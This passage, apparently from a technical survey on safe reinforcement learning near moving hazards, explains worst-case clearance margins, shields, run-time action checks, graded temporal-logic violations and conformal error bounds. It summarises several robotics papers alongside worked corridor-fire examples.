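Often the designer does not know where a hazard will go but does know how fast it can move. Suppose that no part of it can move or spread faster than *v*. After *τ* seconds, the whole hazard must lie within a distance *vτ* of its present position. A place that is now at distance *D* from the hazard will then be at least *D* − *vτ* from it. The agent can therefore guarantee the clearance *r* by choosing only plans that satisfy

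distance(*x*ₜ₊τ, *H*ₜ) − *vτ* ≥ *r* for every *τ* from 0 to *h*

where *x*ₜ₊τ is the agent's planned position and *h* is how far ahead the designer chooses to look. The condition uses only the hazard's present position *H*ₜ, so the agent does not need to predict its path.

If a hazard's top speed is 1 m/s, the required clearance is 1 m and the horizon is 3 seconds, an agent that plans to stand still must be at least 4 m away. If it plans to retreat directly at 0.5 m/s, 2.5 m is enough, and if it can retreat at 1 m/s or more, it needs only the 1 m clearance. With a horizon of 10 seconds, an agent that stands still must be at least 11 m away.

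Worst-case planning also prevents a problem described earlier, in which a revised forecast invalidates a previously safe plan. Suppose the agent follows its plan for one second, then observes the hazard again. The distance from the hazard to any later point in the plan has shrunk by at most *v*. But that point is now one second nearer in time, so the amount to subtract has also shrunk by *v*. The rest of the plan therefore still satisfies the condition. Only the new last second could violate it, so the plan should end somewhere the agent can remain safe.

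The guarantee fails if the hazard moves faster than *v*. It also fails for a hazard that was not in *H*ₜ, such as a second fire that breaks out behind the agent, because limiting a hazard's speed does not limit where a new one can appear.

### Reaching a target that moves

The same reasoning works in reverse when the agent has to reach something that moves. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, consider a robot that must regularly visit a moving charging station while it learns another task. The worst case is now that the station drives away, so they add *vτ* to the distance. The robot's time to spare is

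*τ* − (distance + *vτ*) / (*u* − *d*)

Here *τ* is the time left before the deadline, *v* is the station's top speed, *u* is the robot's top speed, and *d* is the most that disturbances such as wind can reduce the robot's speed. Suppose the station is 20 m away with a top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot can move at 2 m/s or more despite disturbances, and 30 seconds remain. In the worst case the robot has to travel 35 m, which takes 17.5 seconds, so it can spend another 12.5 seconds on its own task.

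Yüksel and colleagues use the time to spare as a control barrier function. At each step, their method changes the learned action only as much as needed to keep the robot on schedule. If there are several targets, the most urgent one determines the correction. The robot observes the targets' current positions and velocities but is not given their future paths.

They tested two tasks in simulated episodes of 300 steps. In the easier one, the robot had to visit either of two moving chargers at least once in every 90 steps, written as G[0,210] F[0,90] (charger 1 or charger 2). It met this requirement in 99.56% of episodes during training. In the harder task, it also had to reach two randomly moving targets within set time windows and stay at each for 10 steps. It succeeded in 95.2% of episodes. In both tasks, the robot earned less reward than a robot without these requirements because it had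 to keep leaving the area where it earned reward.

Most of the failures were late arrivals. When the robot cannot physically stay on schedule, the method relaxes the condition as little as possible, and Yüksel and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting delay. This is reasonable for a charging station, where arriving a little late usually does no harm. It would be much less useful for avoidance, because a robot that leaves a burning room slightly late has already broken the rule.

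The results also depend on simple dynamics in which the robot and the targets can change speed and direction instantly, whereas a car would need time to brake and turn. Yüksel and colleagues suggest allowing for turning time but leave a full treatment of such vehicles to later work.

### What a worst-case guarantee costs

Planning for every possible movement can leave the agent with little room to move. Suppose a hazard on a grid can stay where it is or move one cell left, right, up or down at each step. After *k* steps, it can be in any of 2*k*² + 2*k* + 1 cells.

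| Steps ahead | Cells the hazard could be in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 10 | 221 |

On a 10-by-10 grid, a single hazard near the middle could be in any of 25 cells after three steps. Four well-placed hazards could together rule out almost the whole grid, even though they occupy at most four cells at a time.

The same drawback appears in the corridor when only the timing is uncertain. Suppose the fire still starts in cell 8 and advances two cells per step, but could start at any time. When it starts, the agent can escape only from cells 0 to 4. Since the fire could start at any step, an agent that must never burn has to stay in those cells for the whole episode. It never reaches the goal, even if no fire breaks out.

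The designer could accept some risk instead. If the chance of a fire starting is 1% at each step, an agent that walks straight through cells 5, 6 and 7 has a 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, chance of being caught. The fire could also start in cell 8 just as the agent arrives there, which raises the risk to about 4%. An agent that turns back if the fire starts early would reach the goal safely in about 92% of episodes, retreat to cell 0 in about 4% and burn in about 4%. The crossing therefore satisfies a rule that requires safety in 95% of episodes, but not one that requires 99%. Waiting does not reduce the risk, because the fire is equally likely to start at every step.

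Better information can help an agent more than a larger margin. Suppose a smoke detector gives two steps' warning before the fire starts. By the time the fire starts, an agent in cell 5 or 6 can retreat to cell 4 or lower, and an agent in cell 7 can finish by stepping into cell 8. The agent can therefore cross the corridor without any risk of burning. With only one step's warning, an agent in cell 6 would still burn.

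### Weaker promises that an agent can keep

No robot can always avoid a person who is faster than it is and determined to run into it. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore study guarantees weaker than never colliding. One is passive safety, which means that no collision happens while the robot is moving, written G(moving → ¬hazard). An obstacle may still hit a stopped robot.

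To keep this promise, the robot must always be able to stop before any obstacle can reach it. If it drives at speed *s* and can brake at *b*, it needs *s*/*b* seconds and *s*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. An obstacle with top speed *v* can approach by *vs*/*b* in that time. Ignoring the size of both, the robot therefore needs a distance of at least

*s*²/(2*b*) + *vs*/*b*

A robot moving at 2 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 2.5 m to stop safely if a pedestrian is walking toward it at 1.5 m/s, the assumed maximum. If the robot takes half a second to react, it needs another 1.75 m.

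Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover to check their proofs, which cover every choice of speed limit and braking power, not just tested values. The obstacles can move in any way up to a known top speed. They also prove that a robot under these restrictions can still follow waypoints and pass through intersections. This matters because a robot that never moves is also passively safe, so passive safety alone is little evidence that a robot is useful.

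Passive safety also allows a robot to stop in a dangerous place, such as on a railway crossing or directly in front of a cyclist. Mitsch and colleagues address this with passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid it. This guarantee needs further assumptions about how hard the others can brake and how quickly they react. For robots that cannot see in every direction, another version holds the robot responsible only for collisions in the area its sensors cover.

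All of these promises assume that whatever is moving shares responsibility for safety. That makes sense for pedestrians and drivers but not for a fire. In the corridor, an agent that stands still while the fire burns over it satisfies passive safety.

### Grading violations

Another way to weaken a rule is to grade violations by how serious they are. Robust linear temporal logic, developed by Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider, replaces "true" and "false" with five grades, one for true and four for increasingly serious violations. The grades for the avoidance rule are as follows.

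| Grade of G ¬hazard | What happens in the run |
|---|---|
| True | The agent is never in a hazard |
| Mildest violation | The agent enters a hazard, but from some step onward it is never in one again |
| Moderate violation | The agent keeps entering hazards but also keeps getting out |
| Serious violation | The agent is safe at some steps but eventually stays in a hazard forever |
| Complete violation | The agent is in a hazard at every step |

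Robust linear temporal logic is mainly meant to fix specifications of the form "assumptions imply guarantees", which normally require nothing of the agent once an assumption has failed. *A Science of CPS Robustness* explains that small violations of the assumption should lead to only small violations of the guarantee. In this logic, the implication is fully true only if the guarantee's grade is at least as good as the assumption's.

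Suppose the designer assumed that the fire in the corridor never advances more than one cell per step, but it once advances two. This is the mildest kind of violation of the assumption, so the guarantee may be violated no more severely than that. The agent must eventually leave the fire and stay out. This is better than no requirement, but it still allows the agent to burn before it leaves.

The grades are also coarse. One step in the fire and a thousand steps in the fire both count as the mildest violation if the agent then stays out for good. The grades are even coarser for an episode that ends, because the usual convention treats the last state as repeating forever. The agent therefore cannot keep going in and out of hazards forever, and the moderate grade never occurs. The grades still distinguish an agent that gets out from one that is in a hazard at the end. To measure how long or how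 deeply the agent was in the hazard, a designer would need the cost functions or distance margins described earlier.

### Better formulas do not fix wrong labels

A precise formula is largely wasted if the labels are wrong, because it can only refer to the hazard that the labelling function or the sensors report. When the remote assistant told the Waymo car in Austin that the school bus had no active signals, even a perfect formula about school buses would have let the car pass.

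Margins help with errors of limited size. If a hazard's reported position can be wrong by up to 0.5 m, the designer can require a spatial margin of at least 0.5 m, and the agent will then also stay clear of the hazard's true position. If the reported timing can be wrong by up to two steps, a time margin of two steps gives similar protection. But margins don't help with a hazard that is missing from the data. If the sensors don't detect a fire, the agent can enter it while keeping a large margin from every reported hazard.

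Some labels can be learned. In *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, Yifru and Baheri (2024) start from a rule with missing values. In one test, the rule required the agent to stay outside a given radius of each of eight hazards, whose 16 coordinates were unknown. Their method estimates the missing values from runs that a person has marked as safe or unsafe, trains an agent on the completed rule, and asks the person to judge some of the new agent's runs. It repeats this until enough of the runs are safe. They report that the resulting policies perform about as well as policies trained with the true constraints, but in the experiments a program that knew the true rule marked the runs instead of a person.

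The method corrects the numbers in a rule but not its form. A rule with eight fixed pairs of coordinates cannot represent a ninth hazard or one that moves. If the eight hazards moved at constant velocity, the rule would need at least 16 more numbers, and someone would first have to realise that the hazards move.

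## Checking actions at run time against the current hazards

A run-time check tests each action against the hazards' latest known positions just before the agent carries it out, so unlike a rule with fixed coordinates, it can account for hazards that move.

### Observe, predict, test, replace

A typical check repeats four steps:

1. Observe the agent's state and the hazards.
2. Predict every state to which the proposed action could lead.
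3. Test whether a safe continuation exists from each of those states.
4. If so, carry out the action. Otherwise, replace it with one that passes the test.

Let *F*(*s*, *a*) be the set of states that could follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The check permits *a* if *F*(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *S*ₜ₊₁, where *S*ₜ₊₁ is the set of viable states at the next step.

In the corridor, this check blocks the fatal step from cell 4 to cell 5 at time 4. A check that tested only whether cell 5 would be burning at time 5 would allow the step.

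### Testing an action with a backup policy

One safe continuation is enough to show that a state is viable, so the check does not need the whole set of viable states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a shield that looks for such a continuation by simulation. The designer supplies a backup policy, such as braking to a halt. The shield simulates the proposed action followed by up to *N* steps of the backup policy. It accepts the action only if this path stays safe and ends in a state where the agent can remain safe indefinitely. Otherwise it carries out the backup policy's action, which is safe because the shield has already verified the backup policy from the current state.

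In the corridor, the backup policy could be to go to cell 0. After a move to cell 5, the simulated run ends in the fire, so the shield rejects the move. If the agent stays in cell 4 instead, the simulated run reaches cell 0 at time 9.

Bastani tested the method on a cart that had to move to the right while keeping a pole on top of it within about 9 degrees of vertical. The learned policy was trained on 200-step runs, and at that length it was 100% safe with or without the shield. On 1,000-step runs, its safety fell to essentially zero without the shield but stayed at 100% with it. Bastani defines safety as the share of visited states that are safe, but a policy that kept the pole up for the first 200 of 1,000 steps would score at least 20% on that measure, so the reported figure may instead be the share of runs that were safe throughout. The shield reduced the distance the cart travelled.

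This early result shows that a shield can protect an agent outside its training conditions, but the only change was a longer run, with no new hazards. Bastani also assumes known, deterministic dynamics and accurate perception, and considers stationary obstacles such as walls and trees.

### Shields computed in advance and shields computed online

A shield computed in advance can also account for a moving hazard if the hazard's position is part of the state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grid in which an adversary chases the agent. The software generates a model of the grid automatically, and the resulting shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions at every step. In a second grid, the agent passes lava on slippery tiles that push it sideways with probability 0.1. The safety threshold, which sets how much risk the shield allows, was 0 for the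 adversary grid and 0.01 or 0.001 for the lava grid.

Computing a shield in advance is difficult because it has to cover every combination of positions. On a 10-by-10 grid with an agent and four moving hazards, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, combinations. From any one of them, however, the agent and the hazards can reach at most 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations in one step, if each can stay put or move in one of four directions.

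Online shielding uses this difference by analysing only the states that the agent may soon reach. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), the agent makes decisions only at certain points, like a service robot choosing a direction at the end of a hallway. While the robot is still in the hallway, the shield analyses the next decision, allowing for every movement that other agents could make in the meantime. For each action, it computes the lowest achievable probability of breaking the rule within the next *k* steps. It blocks the action if this probability is too high compared with that of the safest action available.

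Because the threshold is relative, the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. This prevents deadlock, but when every action is dangerous, the shield allows a dangerous one.

Könighofer and colleagues also describe three practical limits. The analysis has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so the agent must be able to wait if it reaches a decision before the analysis finishes. The number of states can still grow very rapidly with *k*. In the grid example, three steps already lead to as many as 25⁵ (nearly 10 million) combinations. The shield covers only the next *k* steps, so the agent may reach a state where every action is risky. They recommend a *k* larger than the number of steps between neighbouring decisions.

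Computing a shield online keeps the hazard's position up to date, but not necessarily the model of how the hazard moves. Georgescu and colleagues criticise existing shields for assuming that this kind of model is fixed and correct. For example, new observations of a fire's front do not by themselves correct a wrong assumption about its speed.

Designers also cannot safely remove a shield after training. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake with and without shields. The shielded agents performed better during training, but in most experiments they learned less safe policies than the unshielded agents. This happened even when the shielded agents received negative rewards for blocked actions.

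### Finding a way round new obstacles

A shield that only blocks actions can keep an agent safe but prevent it from finishing its task. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) therefore designed a shield that also looks for a good replacement action.

Dyna-Q is a learning algorithm that stores a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action in each state, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. It also learns a model of the environment and uses it to practise in simulation. The shield of Jin and colleagues uses these values and this model as follows:

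1. It checks whether the learned policy stays safe for the next *N* steps. If so, the agent follows that policy.
2. Otherwise, it copies the *Q*-values of all states within *N* + 1 steps.
3. It simulates moves from nearby states, replaces any unsafe move with a safe one, and updates the copied values with the results.
4. The agent picks an action using the updated copy, occasionally at random, and the shield checks that action before the agent carries it out.

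The shield then discards the copy. If it changed the original values instead, an obstacle could still affect the agent's choices after disappearing.

Jin and colleagues adapted their test grids from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent could move in four directions or stop. Its reward was 50 for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision and −1 for each step. It trained on one layout for up to 2,000 episodes.

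In one test, obstacles in four cells that had been free in training blocked the learned path. Without a shield, the agent collided with them. A simple shield that replaced every unsafe action with "stop" kept the agent safe but stuck in front of the obstacles. With the new shield at *N* = 0, the agent was still circling in a small area after 30 steps. With *N* = 1, the agent found the new shortest route to the goal.

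In the other test, a gate that had always been open stayed shut until the third time step. The unshielded agent hit it at step 2. An agent retrained with the closed gate learned a 13-step route around it. With the predictive shield and *N* = 1, the agent also set off on this route, but at step 3 the shield detected that the gate was open. The agent turned back, went through and reached the goal four steps sooner than the retrained agent.

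The table gives averages over six starting cells in each grid. Route length is relative to the shortest possible safe route.

| Method | New obstacles: route length | Seconds per step | Gate: route length | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained agent | 1.000 | 0.718 | 1.354 | 0.729 |
| Stop-only shield | never arrives | – | 1.000 | 0.747 |
| Predictive shield, *N* = 0 | never arrives | – | 1.073 | 0.862 |
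| Predictive shield, *N* = 1 | 1.062 | 1.150 | 1.058 | 0.936 |
| Predictive shield, *N* = 2 | 1.046 | 1.764 | 1.050 | 0.965 |

The stop-only shield had the best result at the gate because waiting happened to be the right choice. Jin and colleagues point out that if the gate stayed shut until step 7 or later, the agent should go round instead, but the stop-only shield would leave it waiting.

These experiments provide more evidence about efficiency than about safety, because the stop-only shield was just as safe and looking ahead only improved the route. Jin and colleagues prove that an agent with their shield never breaks the rule if it starts in a safe state, but they assume that the designer has already supplied a correct safety controller, which identifies the safe states at each moment.

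The gate was the only hazard that changed during an episode, and it changed from dangerous to safe. A gate that closed as the agent was passing through would be a harder test. The shield treats the current hazards as permanent when it looks ahead, so it reacted once the gate was open but did not predict the opening.

Jin and colleagues do not claim that their method finds the best route among freely moving obstacles. Their argument for optimality requires stationary obstacles, a complete model and a long enough horizon. A hard safety guarantee among moving obstacles would require planning for the worst case, which could rule out most cells in such a small grid.

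### Hidden changes in how the agent moves

A check can also fail because the agent moves differently than expected. If the floor is unusually slippery, a robot may slide into an obstacle even when it knows exactly where the obstacle is. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) introduces a shield that uses the robot's recent movements to estimate such changes, much as the diabetes shield adapted to each patient.

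The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions *gᵢ* that a neural network learned beforehand:

predicted next state = *b*₁*g*₁(*s*, *a*) + *b*₂*g*₂(*s*, *a*) + …

The functions stay fixed, but as the robot moves, the shield repeatedly refits the weights *bᵢ* to the movements it has observed. The weights therefore implicitly describe the current friction, mass and so on. The policy also receives the weights as an input.

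When the robot comes close to a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. An action passes if the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds *d* + 2Γ, where *d* is the required clearance and Γ is a bound on the prediction error. The bound is doubled because the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacle could be wrong. The shield picks at random from the best-scoring actions that pass. If none pass, it picks the action with the largest predicted distance.

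Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks. At the start of each episode, they scaled gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by factors between 0.3 and 1.7 in training, and between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5 in the test, which also had more obstacles. Across these unfamiliar conditions, the shield combined with a safety term in the training objective consistently gave a good balance of high reward and few violations. CPO was also safe but earned less reward, even though it and the other existing methods were given the true values of the hidden parameters, an advantage in this comparison. The new method made episodes take 5% to 45% longer to run, and the robots were close enough to a hazard to trigger the full check in 7% to 29% of steps.

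The improvement was less consistent when Kwon and colleagues added the same two components to PPO-Lagrangian. The table gives the percentage of steps that broke the safety rule near the end of training, with the shield sampling ten actions at a time.

| Task | Point robot: without | Point robot: with | Car robot: without | Car robot: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 3.35% | 2.86% | 3.36% | 3.79% |
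| Press a button | 2.94% | 2.87% | 3.58% | 3.35% |
| Push an object | 1.15% | 0.92% | 1.14% | 1.12% |
| Follow a circle | 13.38% | 2.42% | 2.57% | 1.01% |

The rate fell sharply for the circle task, barely changed in several other tasks, and rose for the car heading to a goal. Sampling more actions did not reliably help. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to large prediction errors, which can make the shield choose the wrong action.

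Even if only 1% of steps are unsafe, a 1,000-step episode contains ten unsafe steps, so these agents would regularly break G ¬hazard. Like a limit on average cost, the theoretical guarantee restricts how often unsafe steps occur but doesn't rule them out. If the error bound holds with probability 1 − *δ* and a safe action is always available, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most *δ* (2% in these experiments).

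The hidden parameters stayed constant within each episode, and the shield spent the first 100 steps collecting data before it applied its error bound. If friction changed halfway through an episode, its estimate would at first rely on movements from before the change. Kwon and colleagues warn that people could become falsely confident if they trust the guarantee when its assumptions don't hold, and recommend using the shield as one of several layers of protection.

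### How run-time checks fail

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) analyses three reasons why a collision can happen even when each action is checked first: an unsafe starting state, too short a horizon and an unpredictable hazard. In the paper, a simulated robot arm made a decision every 0.1 seconds. The check simulated each proposed action followed by *N* steps of a backup policy that had learned to dodge obstacles, and accepted the action if this simulation contained no collision. Unlike Bastani's shield, it did not require the arm to end up in a permanently safe state.

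A run-time check can only preserve an escape route that already exists. When the arm started in random positions and followed only the backup policy, it avoided collisions for two seconds in 91% to 94% of episodes. In some of the other episodes, no movement could have avoided a collision. The same problem can arise during an episode if a new hazard appears too close to the agent.

Kiemel and colleagues studied the horizon separately by using only starting states with a known escape and letting the arm propose random actions. In one environment, a model space station and an asteroid circled the arm on fixed orbits. In another, a person moved a hand to random targets and ignored the arm. The table shows the average time until a collision. The last column is for the case where the simulation could predict the person's movements correctly.

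| Backup steps simulated (*N*) | Orbiting obstacles | Person, unpredictable | Person, predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 s | 3.7 s | 3.7 s |
| 1 | 6.8 s | 11.1 s | 11.3 s |
| 5 | 170.4 s | 62.9 s | 700.6 s |
| 20 | over 2,000 s | 72.3 s | over 2,000 s |
| 30 | over 2,000 s | 64.5 s | over 2,000 s |

A horizon of one step is too short for an arm that needs time to change direction. A short horizon also fails in the corridor. If the agent proposes to step into cell 5 at time 4, this kind of check needs *N* ≥ 3 to detect that the agent would burn at time 8, so with *N* = 2 it would accept the fatal step.

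Looking further ahead stops helping when the hazard is unpredictable. With a horizon of *N* = 20, the arm avoided the predictable person for more than 2,000 seconds but the unpredictable one for only 72 seconds. The arm and the horizon were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the forecast. Increasing *N* to 30 brought no improvement.

Longer horizons also take more computing time. With *N* = 5, the simulation took longer than the movement it was checking, so a real robot would have received the result too late. Kiemel and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to estimate the risk of a collision directly. Each estimate took less than a fifth of the available time. These networks can account for random movement, but their errors are a new source of failure.

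Acting more cautiously on these estimates can reduce performance. In a third environment, Kiemel and colleagues trained the arm to reach targets while balls flew at it from random directions and the check replaced risky actions. When they raised the share of actions replaced at the start of training from 15% to 30%, the average time between collisions rose from 69 to 89 seconds, but the arm reached 0.52 targets per second instead of 0.70.

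The choice of backup policy also matters. When the backup was to brake, the arm lasted only 14 seconds among the orbiting obstacles and 32 seconds near the unpredictable person. Braking prevented the arm from hitting the table or itself, but every collision was with a moving obstacle, and a stopped arm could not move out of the way.

All of this assumes that the check receives correct and timely information about the hazard. Kiemel and colleagues leave sensor errors to future work. Suppose that in the corridor, the check uses the fire's correct speed of two cells per step but receives each observation one step late. At time 6, its latest observation shows the front in cell 8, so it treats cell 4 as viable. But the front is already in cell 6, and an agent in cell 4 can no longer escape. If the designer knows that the delay is at most one step, the check can place the front two cells closer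 than observed. This correction fails if the delay is longer or the sensors miss the fire.

### Error bounds calibrated on past data

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a safety margin from the errors that a forecast made in the past. Suppose a robot predicts the path of a pedestrian, and the designer has records of 19 earlier episodes. For each one, the designer finds the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any time. For a 90% guarantee, the bound *C* is the 18th smallest of these 19 errors. If the next episode comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among all 20 errors. It is therefore at most *C* with a probability of at least 18/20. The general formula for *K* past episodes and an allowed failure probability *δ* is

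*C* = the ⌈(*K* + 1)(1 − *δ*)⌉-th smallest past error

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If the robot always stays at least the required clearance plus *C* from the predicted path, it keeps the clearance for the whole episode with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*.

The method needs no model of how pedestrians behave, and it can cover hazards that change during an episode if they changed in the same way, and as often, in the past episodes. But the guarantee, like a limit on average cost, applies to the average over episodes, so it can hold even if the method fails in rare ones.

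The guarantee also depends on the new episode having the same conditions as the old ones. If pedestrians begin to walk faster, a bound based on the old prediction errors may be too small. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) note in *When Environments Shift* that ordinary conformal guarantees fail after such a shift. One alternative, adaptive conformal prediction, adjusts the bound as new errors come in, and Kwon and colleagues use it in their shield. Rahaman and colleagues object that it guarantees only an average failure rate over time. If the bound may fail in 2% of 1,000 steps, all 20 failures could come immediately after a fire starts to spread.

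Rahaman and colleagues instead enlarge the bound in advance. If the distribution of errors shifts by at most *r*, they use

*C* + Δ(*r*)

where the correction Δ depends on how they measure the shift. In the simplest case, where no error can grow by more than *r*, adding *r* itself is enough. A large *r* makes the robot very cautious, so they first try to reduce the shift. A generative model learns how forecast errors depend on something the robot can observe, such as traffic density, and produces artificial errors for the current conditions. The correction then has to cover only the difference between the artificial and real errors.

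The test used a simulated vehicle and two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor, with ten shifted environments and a 90% target for the bounds. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, using the old calibration data led to frequent safety violations, and using artificial errors without the correction led to some. With the correction, the vehicle had almost no collisions, and the bounds met the target in all ten environments. Replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions even when the bounds were wrong.

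The generative model was trained on five of the ten environments, and the other five lay next to or between them, so this was a fairly mild test of unfamiliar conditions. Generating enough artificial errors raised the total computing time to as much as half a second per simulated step, which lasted only an eighth of a second. Above all, the guarantee requires a valid value for *r*. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know *r* without prior knowledge, and they estimate it using test data from the same or similar conditions.

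A robot can also cause the shift itself if the hazard responds to the robot's behaviour. For example, pedestrians may react differently once the robot drives closer to them. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an endogenous distribution shift and proposes recalibrating repeatedly as the robot's behaviour changes.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a margin for the reaction before the robot uses a new plan:

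new margin ≥ *q* + *β* × (size of the change in plan)

Here *q* is the error bound measured under the old plan, and *β* is the limit on how strongly other agents can respond to a change of plan. In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the forecast did not account for the pedestrian moving away from the car. When the margin was calibrated only once, at about 0.54, the share of episodes in which the pedestrian stayed within the predicted region fell to nearly zero. When the margin was recalibrated after each change of plan but without the extra term, the share also fell close to zero at first, then recovered. With the extra term, the share stayed at the 90% target throughout, and the margin settled at about 0.78.

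The extra term makes the robot become less cautious only gradually. In a second test, with drones, the margin began at 8 m. The first measurements supported a margin of 1.31 m, but the method reduced it only to 3.82 m because a sudden change of plan might have changed how the other drones flew. By the fifth update, the margin was about 1 m. None of the methods led to a collision in this test, probably because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and reacted little to the changes.

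Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the first margin is safe and that small changes in the robot's plan cause only limited changes in others' behaviour. A pedestrian who suddenly runs because the car came slightly closer could violate the second assumption. Their method also updates the margin only between batches of episodes, so it cannot respond to a new kind of behaviour mid-episode. Rahaman and colleagues leave for future work environments that shift more than once during use.
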